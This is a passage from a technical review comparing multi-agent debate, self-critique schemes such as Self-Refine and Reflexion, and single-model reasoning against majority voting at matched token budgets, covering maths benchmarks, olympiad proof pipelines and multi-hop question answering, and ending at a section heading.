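The vote's advantage over debate comes mostly from mathematics. On multiple-choice questions, debate scored 1.2 points higher than the vote with Qwen and 1.4 points lower with Llama. The vote is still the better choice there because it uses less compute.

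Choi and colleagues also report that the agents' average accuracy was almost flat from one debate round to the next, as expected of a martingale. But this curve starts after the first exchange. On arithmetic, Qwen agents averaged 54.0% accuracy in the first debate round, compared with 81.4% for an agent working alone. A martingale would not produce such a drop, so the exchange itself reduced accuracy. One possible cause is the limit of 512 tokens per answer, which an agent discussing four other solutions would reach sooner.

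Two modified forms of debate, which nudged agents towards the previous round's majority answer, raised Qwen's average over all seven sets from about 73% to 76% after two rounds. A plain majority vote scored 76.9%. A version of debate that used oracle feedback to keep correct answers from changing scored much higher.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse the result. When Choi and colleagues scored Qwen's GSM8K answers with the extraction method from Du and colleagues, debate reached 75.3% and the majority vote 67.0%. When they asked agents for answers in a fixed format, the vote reached 94.0% and debate 88.7%. Part of debate's original advantage may therefore have come from answers that were easier to extract.

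*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with a majority vote that used the same number of generations. It tested 23 open models, with three agents debating over three rounds and the vote taken over nine independent samples. Averaged over four tasks, one agent scored 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Debate used 3.4 times as many total tokens as the vote because its agents had to read much more text. Nearly all of debate's gain came from the first exchange. Agents corrected errors more often than they introduced them, so these models did not follow the martingale exactly. Even so, the six revisions in each debate improved accuracy no more than six additional samples did.

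Ferreira and colleagues also found that long transcripts had silently overflowed the models' context windows, which can make debate look worse than it is. Correcting this moved debate from 1.8 points behind the majority vote to level with it.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found a similar pattern in an audit of nine studies of multi-agent systems, including debate. The systems beat a single greedy chain in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat a sampled baseline. In three of the studies, debate beat the sampled baseline in only 17% to 21% of comparisons.

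### Mixing different models

Models from different developers make different mistakes, so they may gain more from debate than identical copies do. Du and colleagues tested a debate between ChatGPT and Google's Bard on 20 GSM8K problems. Alone, ChatGPT solved 14 and Bard solved 11. In debate they solved 17, only three more than ChatGPT alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, and none beat a single chain of thought in more than 20% of the 36 model-benchmark combinations. They then randomly chose either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B for each agent's turn. All four methods they tried this with scored higher than their average with the two models separately. Du and colleagues' method did best, averaging 76.7%, compared with 72.5% for single chains of thought from the two models.

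But averaging the models makes the baseline weaker than it needs to be, because a user could choose the better one. According to Zhang and colleagues' figures, one chain from GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0%. On the seven benchmarks where a vote is possible, self-consistency with GPT-4o-mini averaged 80.4% and the mixed debate averaged 80.0%. Their mixed-model comparison did not include a vote.

Ferreira and colleagues ran the missing control by comparing debate in 80 teams of three different models with a vote on nine samples from the same three models. Debate scored 1.04 points lower on average, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.61, and won 83 of 320 comparisons. Mixed teams argued more productively than teams of identical models, overturning 64% of wrong first-round majorities compared with 43%. But mixing models also helps a vote. In *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), a vote among three different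 models of 27 to 34 billion parameters beat a vote among five copies of one of them by about two points on each of three benchmarks.

Giving copies of one model different personas, such as a lawyer or a mathematician, is an easier way to create variety, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Du and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on the MMLU exam from 71.1% to 74.2%. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points on three benchmarks, and varied personas recovered only part of the loss.

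### Better and trained debaters

Some models may be better at weighing arguments than the urn model assumes. *When Debate Helps* (2026) compared two small Qwen models under the same protocol. Qwen2.5-3B gained little from debate over a vote, as the martingale predicts, but the newer Qwen3-4B gained in every round. The vote counted the debaters' own proposals, so the study doesn't show whether debate would also beat a vote over more samples with the same compute.

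Debate can also escape the martingale in theory. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that expected accuracy rises if agents give more weight to confident answers, provided that confident answers are more likely to be right. More varied initial answers also help, because a correct one is more likely to be among them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the initial vote when some agent's answer strongly fits the underlying concept. The two proofs do not conflict, because they make different assumptions about how agents treat what they read.

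Training could make agents meet these conditions. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on debates can make an agent's private critique favour the truth, which creates an upward drift. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that such training improved debate by 26.87% on MATH and the models' individual reasoning by 21.51% on another mathematics set. Since a model that reasons better alone also votes better, a fair test compares debate with a majority vote by the trained model, not the original.

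### Tasks without an answer to count

A program cannot take a majority among five translations or biographies, so debate has fewer rival methods on such tasks. Liang and colleagues tested Chinese sentences whose literal translation is misleading. GPT-4 translated one that means "destroy a division of the enemy" as eating the division up. On sentences with ambiguous words, human translators rated GPT-3.5's output 3.14 out of 5. Using an outside scoring model to pick the best of four samples gave 3.16, and debate gave 3.78, higher than GPT-4's 3.41. When the surrounding text resolved the ambiguity, the gain from debate was only 0.10.

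Du and colleagues had models write short biographies of computer scientists and checked them against known facts. Debate scored 73.8% and a single agent 66.0%. They did not test a majority vote because the answers were hard to compare. Ferreira and colleagues repeated the task with biographies of 40 people, added a sampling baseline, and measured the share of checkable claims that were right. Debate scored 55.6%, a single agent 54.6%, and the sampling baseline 64.6% with nine samples. Choi and colleagues found that debate hardly changed scores for news summaries, but they tested only 30 articles.

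When answers can't be counted for a majority vote, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a baseline that takes several independent samples, then makes one more call to read them all and write the final version. The baseline should use the same number of tokens as the debate. He also proves that if every agent reads the same prompt, messages between them cannot add information about the answer, though they can still help a model use the information it has. Debate can help most when agents hold different evidence, but they must also succeed in pooling it. In his experiment with split evidence, debating agents scored below chance on four-option questions.

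## Self-criticism against repeated sampling at equal token cost

In debate, copies of a model criticise one another. Other methods have a model criticise its own answer, or choose among several answers it has written. The papers that introduced these methods usually compared them with a single chain of thought, not with a majority vote over several answers that uses the same number of tokens.

### Three schemes, call by call

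*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model with three prompts. In the first call, the model writes a draft. In the second, it reads the question and the draft and gives feedback, and examples in the prompt encourage it to identify a particular passage and propose a concrete change. In the third, it reads the question and all earlier drafts and feedback, then writes a new draft. The program repeats feedback and rewriting for up to four rounds, or until the feedback indicates that nothing needs fixing, and returns the last draft.

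*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows such a loop working on the gift-bag problem. Like GPT-4o in Khan's test, GPT-3.5 allowed twice for the guests who won't come, and answered $18. When asked to find problems with this answer, it identified the wrong statement as the error but redid the calculation correctly, and the final call gave the right answer of $24. Madaan and colleagues also found partly wrong feedback in a third of the 35 successful refinements they read.

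*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model finish a whole attempt, which an evaluator then marks as a success or a failure. After a failure, another model call writes a short note on what probably went wrong, and the next attempt starts from scratch with the last one to three notes in its prompt. The evaluator can be a grading program, a hand-written rule or the model itself.

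In best-of-N with self-verification, the model writes N independent solutions, as in self-consistency. One more call then reads all of them and picks the one it judges most likely to be correct, instead of taking the most common answer.

### Gains that needed the answer key

Huang and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had used a form of oracle feedback, comparing the model's answer with the correct one after each round and stopping revision if the two matched. Huang's team ran two rounds of review and revision with and without this feedback. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

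| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, with the key | Revised, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

When the answer key is used to revise only wrong answers, correct answers can't get worse, so even random changes raise accuracy. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that tried two of the other four at random after each wrong answer would fix half of the errors on average, raising GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%. With self-criticism and the key, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, only 1.8 points higher, so the criticism added little.

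Without the answer key, the model has to decide whether to change its answer. GPT-3.5 kept its answer on about three-quarters of GSM8K questions, and when it switched, it went from right to wrong more often than the reverse. It switched more often on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues think this is because the wrong options there tend to look relevant, so asking the model to find problems nudges it towards one of them. They also tried three feedback prompts each on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. All of them lowered accuracy, though sometimes by only half a percentage point for GPT-4-Turbo.

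The papers that introduced the schemes contain similar evidence. Self-Refine raised the accuracy of three models on grade-school maths by 0 to 0.2 points, and by 0.7 to 4.8 points when the program told the model which answers were wrong. ChatGPT's feedback on these problems was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. In Reflexion's tests on HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues checked each answer against the correct one and let the model retry only those it had got wrong. With the relevant passages supplied, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 68% to 80% over these retries. Plain chain-of-thought prompting solved none of its failures when it was allowed to retry them, so Reflexion's notes did help the model use the correctness signal, but that signal would not be available in normal use.

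Huang and colleagues found two more unfair comparisons. On the full GSM8K test set, a debate using nine responses scored 83.0%, while a vote over nine responses scored 88.2%. The other comparison used a Self-Refine task in which the model must write text using 20 to 30 given words. The original first prompt didn't make clear that all the words had to appear, but the feedback prompt had the model identify any that were missing. With these prompts, Self-Refine raised coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, a single call covered 81.8%, and adding the revision loop lowered coverage to 75.1%.

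### Matching each method at its own cost

Removing the key makes the information equal but not the budget. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, controlled both. The study used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, and seven methods:

- one greedy chain of thought
- plan-and-solve, which asks for a plan first
- Self-Refine with three rounds
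- Reflexion, with the model as its own evaluator
- a forced version of Reflexion that always runs three rounds
- best of eight with self-verification
- a debate among three agents, with nine calls in total

The 7B model ran only four of these, which makes 36 comparisons over the six combinations of model and benchmark.

The baseline is a curve of accuracy against tokens used. For each question, Mirzaei stored 16 independent chains of thought sampled at a temperature of 0.7. To find the accuracy of a six-chain vote, a program drew six of the 16 at random, took the majority answer, added up the tokens in those six chains, and averaged the results over 200 draws. Repeating this for eight group sizes from 1 to 16 gives the points on the curve without generating more text.

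On GSM8K, the 1.5B model scored 72.0% with one greedy chain, which used 292 generated tokens. Self-Refine also scored 72.0% but used 1,784 tokens. Sampled chains averaged 297 tokens each, so six of them use about as many tokens as Self-Refine. A vote over six chains scored 78.3%, so Self-Refine matched a single chain but was 6.3 points behind repeated sampling with the same token budget.

Most methods' token use doesn't match a whole number of chains. The debate used 2,539 tokens on the same questions, between eight chains (about 2,375) and twelve (about 3,560). Mirzaei interpolates linearly between the scores of the eight-chain and twelve-chain votes, which gives 79.2% at 2,539 tokens. The debate scored 74.0%. Because the true curve rises steeply and then flattens, the interpolated score is slightly too low, which favours the methods being compared with voting a little.

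### Intervals, corrections and power

Every method answered the same questions, so Mirzaei could subtract the baseline's result from the method's result on each question. This removes most of the noise caused by some questions being harder than others. To estimate the remaining uncertainty, a paired bootstrap drew 150 questions at random with replacement and averaged their differences, repeating this 10,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of these averages. For Self-Refine in the example above, it runs from −11.5 to −1.2 points.

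That interval excludes zero, but with seven methods tested, one may well look bad by chance. To account for this, the Holm correction multiplies the smallest of the seven p-values by 7, the next smallest by 6, and so on. Self-Refine's p-value was the second smallest, about 0.016, so it becomes 0.097 and is no longer significant.

The typical standard error of a difference was 2.6 points. A measured difference must be about twice that, or roughly five points, to be distinguishable from zero, and the study would miss a true gap of that size about half the time. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so distinguishing a two-point gap from zero would take nearly 1,000 questions. The bootstrap ignores variation between runs on the same questions, so the intervals for voting, best-of-eight and debate are somewhat too narrow. The earlier retest by Wang and colleagues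 used 100 questions per dataset and gave no intervals.

### None of 36 comparisons favoured the scheme

No method did significantly better than the vote in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method did significantly worse. Some passages of the paper still give totals from an earlier version with 28 comparisons. The table shows the difference from the vote in percentage points for the methods that use many calls. An asterisk marks differences that stayed significant after the correction.

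| Model and benchmark | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Best of eight | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −7.7* | −5.2 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.0* | −8.1* | −5.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7* | −5.3* | −4.9 | −2.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −14.1* | −2.4 |
| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6* | −5.5* | −2.6 | not run |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3* | −10.1* | −2.4 | not run |

If the correction covers all 36 comparisons, only the two largest gaps, −14.1 and −10.1, remain significant, so the evidence for any single cell is modest. The consistency is more convincing, since all 22 differences in the table are negative, although cells in the same row share questions and a baseline and aren't independent. Six of the 36 differences were positive, all from methods that in practice wrote a single chain.

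Self-Refine scored the same as one greedy chain in five of the six rows, despite using more tokens. Its rewrites probably seldom changed an answer, as in the original paper. Forced Reflexion never scored higher than the greedy chain and was up to four points lower. Debate lost least on average. Its three agents all agreed on 48% to 91% of questions after the last round, and it ends in a vote, so it resembles the baseline more than the other schemes do.

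### Judging against counting

Best-of-eight allows a cleaner test because the same eight solutions can also be put to a vote, so only the way of choosing among them differs. The first three columns of figures show accuracy in per cent. The fourth shows on how many of the 150 questions the model's pick differed from the majority answer. The fifth shows how often the model's pick was correct when exactly one of the two was correct.

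| Model and benchmark | One sampled chain | Model picks | Majority vote | Disagreements | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1 | 71.3 | 79.3 | 30 | 12.5% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1 | 46.7 | 58.0 | 55 | 9.5% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4 | 84.0 | 89.3 | 17 | 21.4% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 69.3 | 48 | 3.6% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1 | 90.7 | 92.7 | 8 | 20.0% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 24 | 33.3% |

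Counting was significantly better in all four rows below 7B. At 7B the gaps were 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. For the smaller models, picking was hardly better than taking one of the eight solutions at random, which would score about as well as a single sampled chain. The 1.5B model chose the first solution about three-quarters of the time.

The gap closes as models grow because the model's pick agrees with the majority more often. When the two disagree, the model is still usually wrong, even at 7B. The last column would have to pass 50% for the model's pick to beat the majority vote. Mirzaei sees no trend towards that, but the 7B figures are based on 8 and 24 disagreements, and the study does not cover frontier models.

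The first version of the analysis nearly hid this result because it mistakenly scored best-of-eight by majority vote, which made best-of-eight look level with the baseline. Mirzaei noticed the mistake only because the best-of-eight score matched the majority-vote score to the decimal place.

### A loop that never started

The published version of Reflexion retries only when the evaluator reports a failure. With no answer key, Mirzaei had the model judge whether its own answer was correct. The 1.5B model judged itself correct on all 300 questions, so it never reflected. Its 74.0% on GSM8K, one of the better scores, therefore came from a single chain followed by a short verdict.

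The 3B model retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions. The same code therefore tested a different procedure on each model, which the final score alone would not have shown. Studies of methods with optional steps should report how often those steps run. Mirzaei added the forced version because a different judging prompt might have produced more retries.

An ordinary greedy chain scored 72.0% on the same questions. That should have been the same calculation as the one that scored 74.0%, so the difference suggests that these scores are noisy.

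### What could change the result

Counting only generated tokens favors the self-criticism schemes, which read far more input than a vote does. Mirzaei could reconstruct the input for best-of-eight. It reads 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it writes, because the final call rereads eight full solutions, while the vote reads 0.22 to 0.37. When the budget covered total tokens, best-of-eight's deficit against the vote grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points for the 3B model on MATH-500 and from 7.7 to 9.1 points for the 1.5B model on GSM8K. At 7B the difference remained too small to distinguish from zero. Mirzaei had not stored enough data to repeat this for Self-Refine, Reflexion or debate, but all three reread their own text, so counting input tokens should hurt them too.

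The limit on answer length works in the other direction, favoring the vote. Mirzaei capped every call at 1,024 tokens, and some MATH-500 solutions were cut off before reaching an answer. Single-shot methods lost 10% or more of their answers this way, but a vote needs only some of its chains to finish. On the 109 MATH-500 questions where every 7B method gave a readable answer, best-of-eight went from 2.4 points behind the vote to 2.7 points ahead, which was statistically significant. Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. This subset leaves out the longest and hardest questions, so it isn't the right test either, but the claim that nothing beat the vote depends partly on the cap.

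The study also tested only small models, stored at reduced precision and several generations old, with one prompt and one setting per method. Both benchmarks are mathematics with a single correct answer, where voting works best and self-criticism has the least to improve. Madaan and colleagues found large gains from self-criticism on open-ended tasks, with GPT-4's refined dialogue replies winning 74.6% of comparisons with its first drafts. In a separate test, people also preferred ChatGPT's refined output to all four of its unrefined samples, so extra attempts can't be the whole explanation. The judges were members of the research team, though they didn't know which output was which.

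### When the majority is wrong

As the binomial model predicts, voting hurts when the model favours a wrong answer. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) found that voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of 198 difficult science questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

A good judge could select the correct answer when only a minority of chains reach it, but the model's own confidence does not help identify that answer. Bahuguna found that chains that disagreed with the majority typically stated their answers with near certainty, and the probabilities of the answer tokens did not show which chain was right.

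Training a model to judge may work better than prompting it to. Mirzaei cites a 2025 paper by Fuxiang Zhang, Jiacheng Xu and others in which a trained self-verifier beat majority voting at about 7B parameters. The Qwen model of that size, without verification training, only matched majority voting. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes an 8B verifier that first scores two candidate answers and asks for more only if it rejects both. It beat self-consistency with few candidates and matched it with many, where it used from a third as many tokens to the same number. Part of the saving comes from stopping early, which majority voting could also do once one answer has an unbeatable lead.

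The result can again depend on whether input tokens are counted. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a system that checks solutions and may decline to certify any answer used 44,761 output tokens and 71,628 input tokens per problem. One ordinary solution from Qwen3-14B used 5,284 output tokens and 795 input tokens. Matching output tokens therefore gives self-consistency 8 samples, and matching total tokens gives it 19. Over three runs, the system certified 105 answers, of which 92 were right (88%). Self-consistency got 29 of 35 right (83%). With so few problems, the five-point gap could easily be chance.

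### Checks from outside the model

Criticism is most useful when it rests on a check outside the model's own judgment, such as the result of running code. For programming tasks, Shinn and colleagues had GPT-4 write up to six tests, then ran its program against them. If a test failed, the model read the error, wrote a reflection and tried again. This didn't leak the answer, because GPT-4 never saw the tests used for scoring. The method raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 80% to 91%.

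They then removed parts of the loop on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full loop solved 68%. Reflection without tests solved only 52%, because the model couldn't tell whether its program already worked and kept making harmful edits. Tests without reflection also solved 60%. The 8-point differences are only four problems each, so they are only suggestive, but the harm from reflection without tests fits what Huang and colleagues and Mirzaei found in mathematics.

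The model's own tests can also mislead it. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the loop lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%, and 16% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. All of these comparisons use a single program as the baseline. A fairer baseline would sample several programs and keep one that passes the same tests.

### Olympiad proofs

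Nobody can take a majority vote over proofs, and multi-pass schemes have had their most visible successes here. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, worked on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main contest for secondary-school students. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to value rigour over a final answer.
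2. It reviews and improves its own work.
3. A verifier call, with the same model, checks the proof step by step and lists errors and gaps.
4. An optional call removes mistaken complaints from the list.
5. The model revises the proof, and the process returns to step 3.

The program accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times. If a run fails, the researchers start another.

The procedure solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had given the same models 32 attempts per problem, let each model pick its best attempt and had people grade it. The models scored between 21.4% and 38.1%. MathArena also ran the published code on a 2025 contest for university students, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the procedure and 57.7% without it.

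These gaps are far too large to be noise, but the comparison isn't at equal token cost. Huang and Yang don't fix the number of runs or give a token count. The 32-attempt baseline relies on the model to pick its own best answer, which the small Qwen models did badly. A single call may also have been too short, because Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call and nearly always used them all on the first draft. Some of the benefit of the later calls may come from the extra thinking tokens, which a model with a higher limit could use in one chain.

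Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, give a much fuller account of cost. Their system uses three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general model, one trained further on written proofs and one trained by reinforcement learning. In the first round, the three versions write 384 proofs per problem. Each of the two specially trained versions then judges every proof eight times, and the program accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments give full marks. If no proof passes, the system rewrites the best 16 using their criticisms, for up to eight rounds.

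At the 2026 IMO, the system used 2.31 billion tokens and scored 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. Three of its four complete solutions came from the first round, so they needed generation and checking but no rewriting. The fourth came from the second round.

Rewriting mattered more on a development set of 30 problems. The version trained by reinforcement learning, working alone, had accepted proofs for 7 problems after one round and 23 after eight. Moshkov and colleagues compared different pools of attempts to see whether more first-round attempts would have done as well. A jury of three models from other companies scored the best proof for each problem, with a maximum total of 210 points.

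| First-round attempts per problem | Tokens spent on writing proofs | Jury score |
|---|---|---|
| 128 from the reinforcement-learning version | 0.76 billion | 135 |
| 256 from the same version | 1.59 billion | 139 |
| 128 from that version and 64 from the proof-trained one | 1.55 billion | 159 |

Doubling the number of samples from one model added four points. Using about the same number of tokens on a second model added 24 points, because it solved problems the first could not. Eight rounds of rewriting with the reinforcement-learning version alone reached 180, using at most 1,024 attempts per problem. If every doubling added four points, 1,024 independent attempts would score about 147, so rewriting probably beats repeated sampling here. This comparison is rough because nobody ran that many independent attempts, and the search with rewriting also used a stricter check that took more compute.

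Training made the verifiers much stricter. Moshkov and colleagues tested them on 300 proofs against a jury's marks. With eight unanimous judgments required, the general model accepted 31.6% of the proofs the jury considered wrong. The panel of two trained versions accepted only 1.1%, but it also rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Rejecting a correct proof does less harm than accepting a wrong one, because a rejected proof can still be rewritten, whereas accepting a wrong one ends the search. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) had earlier used a similar approach, with a trained generator and verifier for proofs, and it reports single attempts separately from refinement.

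Model judges can still make the same errors. In the competition, both the system's own verifiers and the jury scored the submitted proofs at about 32 points. The official graders gave 30, because the proofs for Problems 3 and 6 earned only one point each. The researchers continued the search on Problem 6 after the deadline, and in the eighth round it produced a better proof, which independent mathematicians unofficially scored at four points out of seven.

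## One reasoner against a team on multi-hop questions with equal thinking tokens

When Wang and colleagues gave debate and majority voting the same budget, voting did better on every dataset except HotpotQA, where the two performed about equally. HotpotQA's multi-hop questions require combining facts from several passages. Teams should have a better chance on these questions than on grade-school maths, because they divide naturally into steps that separate calls could handle.

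Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, built a harder dataset of multi-hop questions, each with two to four steps, or hops. One question asks in which year Napoleon occupied the city where a certain woman's mother died, and identifies the woman only as the person who introduced the Louis XVI style at court. A model has to work out that the woman was Marie Antoinette, that her mother was Maria Theresa, that Maria Theresa died in Vienna, and that Napoleon occupied Vienna in 1805. A mistake at any hop usually makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each hop right 80% of the time, independently, answers only 41% of four-hop questions correctly (0.8⁴). Trivedi and colleagues also filtered out questions that a model could answer while skipping a hop, a shortcut that many HotpotQA questions allow.

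### One budget and several ways to spend it

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single model the whole thinking budget in one call and compared it with five teams that had to divide the same budget:

- Sequential: one call plans a series of steps, a separate call carries out each step after reading the earlier results, and a last call writes the answer.
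- Parallel subtasks: one call splits the question into independent parts, several calls solve them at the same time, and a last call combines the results.
- Roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic each get a quarter of the budget, and a last call reads what they wrote.
- Debate: two calls answer, each then criticises the other's answer, and a judge picks one.
- Ensemble: several calls answer independently at a temperature of 0.7, and a judge picks one.

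Their main comparison was between a single reasoner and the sequential team, which also reasons in series but has to pass its intermediate results from call to call as written messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes this design as more thinking by one reasoner, since each call reads only the question and the output of earlier calls. On that view, the comparison measures what a reasoner loses by having to summarise its work at fixed points.

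The tests used four-hop questions from MuSiQue and questions from another multi-hop set, FRAMES. The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Budgets ranged from 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens. MuSiQue supplies 20 paragraphs with each question, some containing the evidence and the rest distractors, but the prompts that Tran and Kiela print contain only the question, so the models apparently had to recall the facts from training. Each model graded its own answers against the reference answers, so scores are less comparable between models than between designs.

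### The averages

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four models and two datasets. The third column shows results for a single call prompted for a longer analysis.

| Thinking budget | Single | Single, longer analysis | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
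| 1,000 | 41.8 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single model has the highest average at every budget from 500 tokens up. The sequential team trails it by 3.9 points at 1,000 tokens and never catches up, while roles, debate and the ensemble come within 0.6 points of it at 10,000 tokens.

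The sequential team's deficit varies widely. At 10,000 tokens it was 9 points for the DeepSeek model on MuSiQue and almost nothing for Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate beat the standard single call at every budget, scoring 47.0% against 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited 96 comparisons from the study and found the team ahead in 32. On average, teams scored 0.7 points below the single reasoner, but 0.2 points above it when the sequential team is left out. The evidence against splitting one line of reasoning into steps is therefore much stronger than the evidence against teams in general.

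The paper's confidence intervals are not much help in judging these gaps. For Qwen's 27.1% on MuSiQue, the interval runs from 26.8% to 27.6%, but sampling error from having only 1,175 questions would alone give about ±2.5 points. Several scores even lie outside their own intervals.

A count of individual questions is more reliable. On MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly only as a single model and 72 only as a sequential team. If the two were equally good, those 196 questions would split about evenly, give or take 7, so a split of 124 to 72 is very unlikely to be chance. Qwen's split of 96 to 60 is also unlikely to be chance, so the sequential team was worse in both cases.

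Tran and Kiela then removed the cap and ran five Gemini versions on MuSiQue. The single model scored higher each time, but in four of the five versions it led by only 0.2 or 0.3 points, or three or four questions. The newest version, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% as a sequential team. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 29.6% alone in this test, although it had scored 33% to 34% at every cap from 500 tokens up. The paper gives no reason for this drop in the baseline, which is as large as the gap between the designs.

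### Caps and actual use

The budgets were upper limits, and the models rarely reached the larger ones. At the 10,000-token cap, the single model used between 724 and 1,687 thinking tokens on average, depending on the model and dataset. Debate roughly tied with the single model at this cap but used between 2,496 and 6,615 tokens, which was 2.5 to 4.5 times as many in each case.

That makes the single model look better, but nobody tested what it could have done with the rest of its token allowance. On MuSiQue, Qwen's single chain stopped after 1,462 tokens while its debate used 4,465, enough for three chains and a vote. The study did not include a majority vote. The ensemble comes closest, but its judge reads only final answers, and Mirzaei found that small models pick badly among finished solutions even when they can read them in full. The debaters also see only each other's final answers,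 while those of Du and colleagues exchanged full solutions. Sharing only final answers makes both the ensemble and the debate weaker than they need to be.

At the 100-token cap, the sequential team led the single model by 7.4 points, and much of that lead came from extra computation. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the team used 281 to 320 thinking tokens and the single model used 84. According to Google, this model's minimum budget is 128 tokens, so each of the team's calls presumably ran at about that minimum. On the two open models, where the cap held, the lead was only about 2 points. Even there, the thinking-token count excludes the plan and the messages between calls. The single model was instructed to return only the answer, whereas the team could write intermediate results outside the budget.

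When a single Gemini 2.5 Flash model answered MuSiQue questions, the text of its visible thoughts stayed at about 250 words, or some 360 tokens, as the cap rose from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. The API's count of thinking tokens grew from 637 to 1,687 over the same range, and Tran and Kiela concluded that the API inflates its counts. A simpler explanation is that the visible text is a summary, as Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking* states, while the budget and the reported count both refer to the full thinking.

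Summarisation doesn't explain the mismatch at the smallest budget, a 100-token cap. The sequential team's visible thoughts on MuSiQue came to about 670 tokens, eight times the 84 that the API reported, and a summary should not be longer than the text it summarises. Google also warns that a model may overshoot or undershoot its thinking budget. In a thread on Google's developer forum titled *Latest @google/genai with 2.5 flash ignoring thinking budget*, one user reports asking for 1,024 thinking tokens and getting 8,910. Tran and Kiela therefore matched the requested budget, the only quantity they could control, and advise other researchers to disclose the discrepancy.

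Newer models can have the opposite problem and use too many tokens. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high effort setting spent 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning in a single call and sometimes ran out of room before finishing its answer. Raising the cap didn't help because the thinking grew to fill it. The researchers ran each company's model at its own effort setting and reported token use as one of the results. This avoids forcing a model into an unnatural setting, but it doesn't hold token budgets equal.

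A cap on thinking also differs from a cap on everything the model writes. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model had to fit both its reasoning and its answer to each GSM8K problem into 512 tokens. Most chains broke off before they reached an answer. Accuracy was below 6% when the scorer required a proper answer, and 56.9% when it used rules to extract one from the unfinished text. Comparisons at small budgets can therefore depend heavily on how the experimenter scores unfinished chains.

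### A prompt that moved the baseline

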